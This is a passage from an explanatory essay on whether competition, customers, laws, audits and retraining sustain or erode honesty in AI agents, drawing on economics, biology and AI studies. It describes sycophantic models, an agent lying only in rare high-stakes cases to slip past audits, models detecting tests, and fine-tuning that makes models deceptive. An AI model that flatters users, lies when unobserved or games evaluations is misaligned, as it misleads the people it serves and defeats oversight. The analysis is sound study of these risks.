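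Even partial repayment of the cost helps a firm survive. In the earlier example with 20% growth volatility, where a 1% cost slows growth by 2 points a year, the honest firm has a 24% chance of outlasting a lean rival of equal size. If buyers repay 60 cents of each dollar of that cost, the chance rises to 39%.

All this assumes the firm can negotiate a separate price with each insurer. If it has to charge everyone the same price and adds $3, only the fifth willing to pay it will stay. The firm earns $2 more per job from them than the lean firm does from its customers, so it can survive as a small, profitable firm. A minority of buyers can therefore sustain a value even when its average net cost is positive, if they pay more than it costs.

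### Why a premium can keep a seller honest

A seller could also take the extra money and cheat. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when it would pay not to. Suppose cheating saves a firm *g* per job, and customers who trust the firm pay a premium *P* above its costs. After a year they all discover the cheating and leave. At a yearly interest rate *r*, the premiums the firm would lose are worth *P*/*r* today, so a firm with steady sales stays honest if

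*P* > *r* × *g*

If cheating saves a firm $1 a job and the interest rate is 10%, a premium of ten cents a job is enough to keep it honest. If half its customers would leave each year anyway and not be replaced, the premium would have to be $1.20. If customers instead took ten years to discover the cheating, it would have to be about $1.59. In Klein and Leffler's model, a cheating firm also expands its sales before customers find out, which raises the required premium further.

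In one model, competition can destroy honest conduct by removing the premium, the amount by which price exceeds cost. A firm that only just covers its costs has nothing to lose by cheating. Buyers know this, so they pay only for the lowest quality. A premium can survive the arrival of new firms if firms spend it on things they can't resell, such as advertising. This spending works as a deposit, which a firm forfeits if it cheats.

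Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake. The premium they describe therefore protects honest behaviour but not honesty as a value. An agent that told the truth only when it was profitable would earn just as much as one that valued honesty, until it could gain more from a lie than its reputation was worth.

### Owners who care

Some owners do care about ethical conduct, and economists disagree about how competition affects them. Shleifer's *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* (2004) treats ethical conduct as something owners buy out of their profits. When a rival cuts its costs by employing children or bribing customs officials, prices fall, and the owner earns less and spends less on ethical conduct. If the owner of the claims firm will spend a fifth of the profit on honesty, a profit of $5 a job is enough to cover the $1 cost, but a profit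 of $2 provides only 40 cents.

Shleifer doubts that customers will make firms behave more ethically, since most want cheap shoes and don't care who makes them. He expects protests to work best on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike. But he is optimistic about the long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies spend more on ethical conduct and enforce their rules better.

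Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach a different result, that under fairly general conditions the intensity of competition has no effect on how ethically a firm behaves. Their firm chooses a price and a level of ethics, *a*. A small increase in ethics raises the cost of each job by *c*′(*a*) and lowers what buyers will pay by *φ*′(*a*), which is negative if buyers like ethical firms. The owner values the good it does at *α* × *W*′(*a*) per job, where *α* is how much the owner cares. If the firm adjusts its price to leave buyers exactly as satisfied as before, it keeps the same number of jobs. That number multiplies every term, so it cancels, and the firm raises its ethics until

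*α* × *W*′(*a*) = *c*′(*a*) + *φ*′(*a*)

How easily customers switch doesn't appear in the equation because two effects cancel. When competition is tougher, a scruple that buyers dislike drives away more of them, but each lost customer would have brought in less profit.

Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer because they make a different assumption about what owners do when they get poorer. Shleifer assumes they spend less on ethics, whereas Dewatripont and Tirole assume they always trade profit for ethics at the same rate. Shleifer's assumption seems more realistic for a small firm with one owner. A large company's profits may hardly change how rich its thousands of shareholders feel.

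Even on Dewatripont and Tirole's assumptions, the result fails if firms can't adjust their prices. If a regulator fixes the price, firms can compete only through their conduct, so tougher competition makes them less ethical when buyers prefer misconduct and more ethical when buyers dislike it. A firm also can't sell below cost for long. An owner who would give up $1.50 a job for honesty will accept an extra cost of $1, but if that brings the firm's cost to $101 and lean rivals push the price down to $100.50, the firm loses 50 cents on every job. When competition for buyers who prefer misconduct is intense enough, all firms become nearly as unethical as the least scrupulous one. Dewatripont and Tirole cite evidence from American hospitals, where non-profits that faced more for-profit competitors tied managers' pay more closely to profit.

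The result also concerns what owners choose, and is little help in predicting whose firms grow. An owner who stays honest as competition gets tougher may still slowly lose market share.

### Choosing partners

Biologists have a more hopeful theory, that being able to choose partners stabilises cooperation because partners compete to be chosen. Hammerstein and Noë (2016) argue this in *Biological trade and markets*, which reviews cases of animals and plants trading services without contracts or courts. The Hawaiian bobtail squid, for example, houses bacteria whose glow hides its silhouette, and it somehow eliminates those that don't glow. More competition among sellers should therefore make them behave better, as long as buyers can tell who cheated and go elsewhere.

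Cleaner fish provide a good test of whether a choice of partners discourages cheating. They eat parasites off larger "client" fish but prefer to cheat by biting off the clients' protective mucus, which makes the clients jolt. Adam (2010), in *Competition encourages cooperation*, followed butterflyfish in 32 territories on a reef in French Polynesia. Cleaners gave priority to clients that could choose among several cleaning stations, but they didn't cheat those clients less often. Clients often chased a cleaner that had bitten them, so punishment may explain some of the cooperation that the theory attributes to choice.

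*The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* (Triki, Li Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment that removed half the cleaners from a reef. The remaining cleaners faced less competition, but their clients jolted, a sign of being cheated, no more often than before. In the paper's own experiments, well-fed cleaners cheated less than hungry ones, but only when the temptation was small. Competition seems to improve the part of the service that is easiest to compare, such as waiting time, more reliably than it prevents cheating.

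| Theory | Effect of tougher competition on honest conduct |
|---|---|
| Klein and Leffler | Honesty ends once competition removes the premium |
| Shleifer | Less honesty at first, perhaps more as societies get richer |
| Dewatripont and Tirole | No effect if prices can adjust and firms can cover their costs |
| Dewatripont and Tirole, with fixed prices | Less honesty if buyers prefer misconduct, more if they dislike it |
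| Hammerstein and Noë | More honesty if buyers can recognise cheats and leave |

### What buyers have paid for

Some shoppers pay for ethics. In *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) put labels on bulk coffee in an American grocery chain. Sales of the two most popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of a generic one. Raising the price of the more expensive coffee by 8% hardly affected its sales, but raising the price of the cheaper one by 9% cut its sales by 30%. An 8% premium would cover most of the measured costs of honesty in AI, so the result is encouraging for sellers whose customers resemble the buyers of the more expensive coffee.

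Insurers may not be willing to pay for an honest claims agent. A coffee drinker gets a clear conscience for a few cents, but an insurer would have to pay for the agent and also give up the money that misleading letters would save. The agent's honesty benefits claimants, who don't choose the agent.

Car inspections have the same structure, because the driver pays for the test but other people breathe the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) studied 28 million inspections in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Competition on price was restricted, so the result fits Dewatripont and Tirole's prediction for fixed prices. Their theory implies that more competition needn't have this effect when sellers can set their own prices. Dewatripont and Tirole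 also cite a laboratory experiment by Bartling and others, in which sellers set prices and chose between a clean product and a cheaper, polluting one. More competition didn't make the participants care less about pollution.

The evidence on AI is weaker, because most of it concerns what people say they want. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if AI then developed more slowly, but they gave up nothing by saying so. Purchases are better evidence but harder to interpret. Some of the companies that paid more for closed models on OpenRouter may have been paying for trustworthiness, but the usage data can't separate that from their other reasons.

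### Customers who prefer flattery

Customers can also reward an agent for lacking a value. If they would pay 50 cents more for an agent that flatters them, an honest agent that costs $1 extra has a net cost of $1.50.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that eleven leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. The simulated customers in *Moloch's Bargain* likewise rewarded some messages that misled them.

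In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that a few expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but trials with users had looked good. The training had also included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so customers' tastes affected the model during training, where selection is much faster than in the market.

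Small differences in user loyalty add up. If a flattering model keeps 99% of its users each month and a candid one keeps 98%, the candid model's user base shrinks by about 31% relative to the flattering model's over three years. OpenAI's reversal suggests that flattery can become obvious enough to embarrass its maker. Milder flattery, which users enjoy without noticing, is probably more dangerous to honesty.

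### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, a very large customer, tried to make Anthropic give up some of its limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms ruled out using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on a later court opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused on the 26th. In March he declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within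 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The judge also blocked a government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order barring military contractors from doing any business with it. But on 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail.

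Anthropic then asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. In late November, Morse (2026) still thought a rehearing was likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, at least ten times the value of the contract. Anthropic is suing, so it has a reason to put the figure high, but the order of magnitude is plausible because the designation also stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. A customer with this much power over other customers can make a value cost a company far more than the loss of that customer's own business.

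Some customers rewarded the refusal. CNBC reported at the end of February that Claude had become the top free app in Apple's US App Store. Free downloads are worth much less than government contracts, though, and some people may have installed the app because it was in the news. Nobody outside Anthropic can say how much its limits cost it on balance. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within days of the refusal, so the department still had access to AI while it waited for the courts.

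### Rules that bind every competitor

A law can remove the disadvantage without anyone paying a premium. If every firm has to spend 1% of its revenue on safety testing, they all grow a little more slowly and the odds between them stay the same. They may all earn less, but as long as the state enforces the law, none gains by being the first to stop testing.

Three American states now have such rules for the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require developers with revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the news site The Paypers. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and is the first state law to require yearly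 independent audits, which start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws equalise only some costs. They require every covered developer to write reports, but they don't require anyone to build an agent that refuses to mislead claimants, so only developers that choose to build one bear the cost of the options it refuses. Fixed costs also take up a larger share of a smaller firm's revenue. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion.

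New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest firms its law covers. A firm that could save 1% of revenue by breaking the rules would need some other reason to obey, such as fear of larger fines later or of losing customers.

A rule puts the firms it covers at a disadvantage against those it doesn't. The firms it misses include developers just below the revenue threshold and perhaps foreign ones that let anyone download their models. If covered firms bear a 1% cost and an outside rival bears none, the covered group's odds against the rival fall by 1% a round, while each firm's share within the group stays the same. A state can prevent this by applying the rule to everything sold there, wherever the developer is based. That is easier when the developer runs the model as a service than when customers run it on their own computers.

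### Paying for appearances

The main objection to relying on customers is that they can reward only what they observe. If a firm can convince the fifth of insurers willing to pay for honesty that its agent is honest by spending five cents a job on marketing, it collects the same average of 60 cents as a firm that spends $1 on real honesty, so customers' demand for honesty favors firms that only look honest.

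Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, challenge Dewatripont and Tirole by assuming that buyers know how ethical an industry is on average but not which firms are ethical. Suppose honesty costs a firm $1 per job, and insurers would pay $3 more per job if the whole industry were honest. If one firm of five becomes honest, every firm can charge 60 cents more, which doesn't cover the honest firm's $1. With only two firms in the market, the honest firm could charge $1.50 more and would come out ahead. More competitors therefore mean less honesty.

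Selection against the honest firm is even stronger than this suggests, because the four lean firms also collect the 60 cents, so its disadvantage against them is still the full $1. But Baland and Ferroni's argument also works in reverse. If buyers like flattery but can't tell which firm supplies it, a firm gains less by flattering them, and firms become more candid as competitors are added.

Audits could reveal the difference between firms, but only if auditors report what they find. New York's garages were in effect auditors whom the drivers chose and paid. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. In the experiment, some plants were instead randomly assigned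 auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution. The success of audits of AI developers may also depend on who picks the auditor and who pays.

An honest auditor also has to find the misconduct. If an agent misleads one claimant in a hundred, a random sample of 1,000 letters will almost certainly include some misleading ones. But if it lies only once in 100,000 jobs, when $1 million is at stake, the same sample has only a 1% chance of including a lie. Lying that rarely is still worth an average of $10 a job, a tenth of the price. Auditors could write test cases in which a lie would be very profitable and see what the agent does, but this works less well on models that can detect tests.

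## How values can decay when nothing selects for them

Auditors and customers will probably miss a lie that an agent tells once in 100,000 jobs, so honesty in situations that rare may earn a firm nothing. This honesty can disappear even if it costs the firm nothing, because each retraining of the model may damage it and the firm loses no sales when that happens.

Biologists call this condition relaxed selection. *Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009) uses the term for an environmental change that weakens or removes a source of selection that used to maintain a trait. In a dark cave, for example, a fish with bad eyes does as well as one with good eyes, so selection no longer removes faulty copies of the genes for eyes.

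### Errors against selection

Suppose each new copy of an agent has a small chance *u* of losing a value by mistake, and that an agent without the value grows more slowly by a fraction *b* per round. Errors then take a fraction *u* of the value's holders each round. If a share *q* of all agents lack the value, the average agent grows more slowly than the holders by *b* × *q*, so the holders gain at about that rate. The two effects cancel when

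share lacking the value = *u* / *b*

With an error rate of 0.1% and a benefit of 1%, a tenth of agents lack the value at any time. If the benefit falls to 0.2%, half of them lack it. If it falls to 0.1% or less, errors outpace selection and eventually no agent has the value.

This assumes that errors never restore a lost value, which is roughly right for anything complicated. Lahti and colleagues describe fruit flies that lost a wing spot because between two and seven letters of their DNA changed. Random changes could alter many other letters before reversing those few.

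If the value has no benefit, an error rate of 0.1% reduces its share of agents from 99% to 1% in about 4,600 rounds. Selection against a cost of 0.1% takes twice as long because it starts slowly while lean competitors are rare, whereas errors affect the same fraction of holders in every round.

Population size makes little difference to this kind of decay. Among *N* agents, about *N* × *u* lose the value each round, and each of those has a 1/*N* chance of becoming the ancestor of the whole population. *N* cancels, so a loss that will take over appears about once every 1/*u* rounds in a population of any size.

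Population size matters for a value with a small benefit. Below the drift threshold, selection is too weak to remove a slightly harmful value or to keep a slightly helpful one. By Kimura's formula, if a value gives a 0.1% advantage in an effective population of 100, an agent that loses the value is 90% as likely to take over as it would be if the value had no effect. In a population of 10,000, such an agent has almost no chance of taking over.

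When there are few competitors, luck outweighs a 1% cost, which can help honesty survive. But luck also outweighs a 1% premium from customers who like honesty. In a market of five laboratories, the outcome depends mostly on how often laboratories lose honesty and how often they restore it, even if honesty gives them a slight advantage.

### Decay or removal

A trait can also disappear because losing it saves resources or improves something else. This kind of loss should be fast and should happen in much the same way in separate populations, since all of them can gain from it. Decay by error should be slow, depend on the error rate, and damage different abilities in different populations.

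Unused traits can last for tens of thousands of years. California ground squirrels near Lake Tahoe have lived without snakes for an estimated 70,000 years. They have lost nearly all their resistance to rattlesnake venom, but they still recognise a rattlesnake and throw sand at it. Arctic ground squirrels, which have lived without snakes for about three million years, have neither venom resistance nor fear of snakes. Lahti and colleagues suggest that behaviour may outlast physical defences because it relies on nerves and hormones that other useful behaviours also need, though nobody had demonstrated this directly in the wild.

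Trembling aspens provide one of the few measurements of slow decay in nature. They can spread by cloning, so a clone can go for centuries without needing fertile pollen, and older clones produce less of it. The decline is between 0.01% and 0.1% a year. Worms at a polluted site changed much faster, losing most of their resistance to cadmium within 9 to 18 generations of a clean-up. Errors alone would hardly cause so rapid a loss, and selection and the arrival of non-resistant worms from cleaner water probably contributed.

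Selection, and not only decay, seems to have played a part in the blindness of cavefish. In the Mexican cave tetra, stronger activity of a gene called *sonic hedgehog* gives the fish more taste buds and also kills the lens of the developing eye. Selection for finding food by taste may therefore have caused blindness as a side effect. Lahti and colleagues report that most studies that looked for a role for selection in the loss of a trait found one. The loss of a trait is therefore weak evidence of decay by error, and the same is true when a model stops refusing something.

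Another of their cases shows how a value could survive but stop working. Village weaverbirds recognise and throw out eggs that cuckoos lay in their nests. On islands without cuckoos, the birds kept this ability, but their own eggs came to vary so much in colour that they could no longer tell which were foreign. A claims agent might likewise still refuse to write anything it recognises as misleading, but lose the detailed knowledge of policies it needs to recognise misleading sentences.

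### Fifty thousand generations on glucose

Lenski's glucose-fed *E. coli* allow a better test, because they don't need most of the genes that let them live on other foods, and some of the twelve populations mutate much faster than the rest. If errors cause the decay, the fast-mutating populations should lose those abilities sooner.

At first, the evidence seemed to point away from decay through lack of selection. In 2000, Cooper and Lenski argued that the narrower diets Cooper had found were mainly a side effect of useful mutations. Most losses came early, when the bacteria were improving fastest, and separate populations tended to lose the same functions. After 20,000 generations, the populations with high mutation rates had not lost significantly more than the rest. In *The Origins of Specialization*, Cooper (2014) adds that mutations with no effect take over a population at the rate they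 arise, about one per thousand generations in the original strain. That makes about 20 across the whole genome in 20,000 generations.

Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, challenged this with a different measurement. The earlier work had measured respiration, and by that measure the bacteria had got worse even on glucose, on which they were in fact growing much better. Leiby and Marx measured growth itself on a range of foods:

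| Populations | Gains in growth rate | Losses in growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve, after 20,000 generations | 165 | 99 |
| All twelve, after 50,000 generations | 119 | 167 |
| High mutation rate, after 50,000 generations | 39 | 115 |
| Normal mutation rate, after 50,000 generations | 80 | 52 |

After 50,000 generations without eating most of the foods, the populations with a normal mutation rate had still improved on more foods than they had declined on. Nearly all the net damage was in the populations with a high rate. Cooper accepted that both processes had contributed. Defences also weakened. *Changes in Intrinsic Antibiotic Susceptibility during a Long-Term Evolution Experiment* reports that, without antibiotics, the same populations became more sensitive to a drug ten times as often as they became more resistant.

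If AI is similar, how fast an unused value decays depends mainly on how much each round of copying damages it. Copying a model's weights does no damage because the copy is exact, so a billion running copies can stay honest for as long as nobody changes them. Errors enter when developers train a new model on an old one's output or fine-tune the old one for a new purpose.

### When models learn from generated text

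Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, shows that repeatedly training on unfiltered generated text is a form of drift. Take a body of text with *M* words. In each generation, a model learns how common every word is, then replaces a fraction *α* of the text with words drawn at random at those frequencies. A rare word's expected frequency stays the same, but its actual frequency wanders, and a word that reaches zero can't come back. When the model replaces all the text, this is exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard name for the idealised market in which every place goes to a copy of a randomly drawn firm. In general, the effective population size is

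Ne = *M* / (*α*(2 − *α*))

Riis's formula is half this because it follows the convention for organisms with two copies of each gene. If the model replaces all the text, Ne equals the number of words. If it replaces a quarter, Ne is 2.3 times as large and drift is correspondingly slower, so words take longer to disappear. But the chance that a word eventually disappears is one minus its starting share of the text, whatever *α* is.

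Riis tried this on the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin, using simple models that predict each word from the two before it. After the models had replaced the whole text twelve times, 41–47% of each author's vocabulary remained, but only 17–21% of the three-word sequences. When the models replaced a quarter of the text each time, 83–86% of the vocabulary remained.

The result for sequences is probably more relevant to values, because acting on a value requires a link between a situation and a response. A model could keep every word in a sentence about correcting mistakes but lose the habit of writing it when a particular mistake comes up. Riis doesn't claim that large language models follow these equations, which describe much simpler models.

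Neural networks also depart from pure drift. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, trained a network to draw handwritten digits, then trained each new copy only on the previous copy's drawings. Thirty kinds of digit shrank to one within fifteen generations, faster than under drift alone, because this network overproduced the kinds that were already common. Networks that generated sequences lost variety more slowly than under drift alone, because they also gave some probability to sequences absent from their training data.

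Adding real examples slows or stops the loss. When 10% of the digits in each generation were real, the drawing network kept all thirty kinds. Gilestro found that the effect depends on the number of real examples, not their share of the training data. In the mathematical model, ten real examples per generation preserve 95% of the original variety, whether the model trains on two hundred examples or two million.

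That 95% is an average over all items, and rare ones need far more help. An item with frequency *p* appears at least once among *m* random real examples with probability

1 − e^(−*mp*)

With *m* = 1/*p*, this is 63%.

### A rule that matters once in 10,000 letters

Suppose the honest claims agent tells claimants when the insurer has underpaid them, which comes up in one letter in 10,000. Each new version trains on 100,000 practice letters that the previous version wrote about invented claims, and at first about ten of these mention an underpayment. If each version reproduces the frequencies it learned, apart from chance variation, there is about an 18% chance that no such letters remain after ten versions and a 40% chance after twenty. This can happen even though the rule of telling them costs nothing in this example and no competitor gains from its disappearance.

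The developer can protect the rule by adding real letters that people have checked:

| Random real letters per version | Average number about underpayments | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least one in each of ten versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | Almost none |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 99.3% | 93% |

These numbers are a minimum, because a single letter can still drop out when the next version writes its own practice letters, and one example may not teach a model much. Gilestro cites a study in which about 250 documents were enough to implant a rare behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If the underpayment rule also takes 250 examples, random sampling would require 2.5 million real letters for every version.

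A developer who searches the insurer's records for underpayments needs far fewer letters, only the 250. Targeting also worked better in Gilestro's simulations, where real data aimed at one topic out of ten preserved about half of that topic's rare items, while the same amount spread over all ten topics preserved 7%. But someone has to know about a rule to search for examples of it, so a habit of the original agent that nobody wrote down could disappear without anyone thinking to look for it.

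### What fine-tuned models lose

Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face often differ from their parent models even in basic descriptive data. Laufer and colleagues found that the licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 cases and the listed task in 23%. If a value such as honesty disappeared as often as licences change, about 52% of models would still have it after four generations. The formula for errors against selection implies that customers would have to give honest models an advantage of more than 15% per generation to keep any in the population.

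Licences aren't behaviours, so the rate for values could be far from 15%. The licence changes also aren't random errors, since 84% of them fit a single ordering from one type of licence to the next. But one of the changes removes something like a value. The licence for Google's Gemma models forbids certain uses, including sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a modified model to pass on the terms. When it changes in Gemma's descendants, it most often becomes the Apache or MIT licence, which have no such restrictions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action.

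Losses may also become harder to notice over generations of models. Developers describe a model's uses and risks in a document called a model card, and a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derived models' cards contain wording that suggests software generated them.

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can damage its behaviour well outside that subject. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, an OpenAI study, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give bad medical advice. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score fell by 0.46 on general questions about alignment and by 0.27 on following OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. They also cite earlier work in which training a model to write insecure code made it deceptive and harmful in unrelated conversations.

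Both experiments used harmful training data, so they are better evidence of how far damage can spread than of how often ordinary fine-tuning causes it. An insurer that fine-tunes an agent on past letters written by its staff might do much less damage. But if some staff misled claimants in those letters, the insurer would be training on harmful data without meaning to.

### What counters the decay

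Practising old skills while learning new ones seems to prevent forgetting. In another of Gilestro's experiments, language models learned a new skill in each of six generations, training on 300 examples of the new skill and 150 of earlier ones. Accuracy on the first skill rose from 85% to 88%. Every version included this practice, so the experiment doesn't show how much the models would have forgotten without it.

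A developer can also provide the selection that the market doesn't, by testing each new version for the value and rejecting those that lack it. Suppose 15% of new versions lose the value. If the test rejects half of the versions without it, about 18% of released models will lack the value in the long run. If it rejects 95% of them, about 1% will. For a rule that applies as rarely as the one about underpayments, the test has to include invented underpayments, because a random sample of claims would hardly ever contain one.

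The test also has to measure the right thing. Riis finds that the richer structure in generated text disappears when the published text simply reflects what is already typical, but some of it can last indefinitely when publishers select for quality or correctness. Gilestro simulated a population of agents that earned points only for agreeing with each other, and they settled on a confident wrong answer. Gilestro acknowledges that this result follows from the design, but a developer could make the same mistake by approving any new agent whose letters resemble the old agent's.

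Jagadeesh and colleagues made selection for values part of training. They replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement learning data with conversations in which the grader rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better than one given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit to users, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. When the grader instead rewarded general helpfulness in the same conversations, the researchers found no significant improvement, so the gains came from what the grader rewarded.

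The competitive disadvantage seems small. The model did at least as well as the comparison model on tests of science, mathematics and coding, and scored 7 points higher on coding. But it refused 2.7% of everyday requests, while the comparison model refused 1.5%. If every extra refusal meant a lost job, it would lose an extra 1.2% of jobs, similar to the loss from the better methods of safety training.

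The training carried over to other subjects, which is the most encouraging result for rare values. A model whose extra conversations were all about health improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at coding tasks. If honesty in different situations depends on the same parts of a model, practice in common situations could preserve it in rare ones, much as other useful behaviours may have preserved the squirrels' response to snakes. The developer might then need far fewer letters about underpayments.

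Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested whether the traits persist under pressure. When a prompt told the models to act as a bad medical adviser, the ordinary model's average score on health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the specially trained one fell from 0.455 to 0.336. The researchers then fine-tuned the specially trained model to give bad medical advice:

| Test | Drop without the trait training | Drop with it |
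|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, a test of medical answers | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| General alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behaviour | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The training did little to stop the model from learning to give bad medical advice, but it greatly reduced the damage elsewhere. However, the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, and the researchers point out that a long run of ordinary reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour just as hard to change. The test also covered only one episode of fine-tuning, whereas a value in a family of models has to last through many in a row.

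Training that makes good traits last could also make bad ones last. Jagadeesh and colleagues warn that developers could lock in traits they don't want, and cite earlier research in which misaligned behaviour survived safety training. Developers therefore need to be fairly sure that a model's values are right before they make it resistant to later changes.
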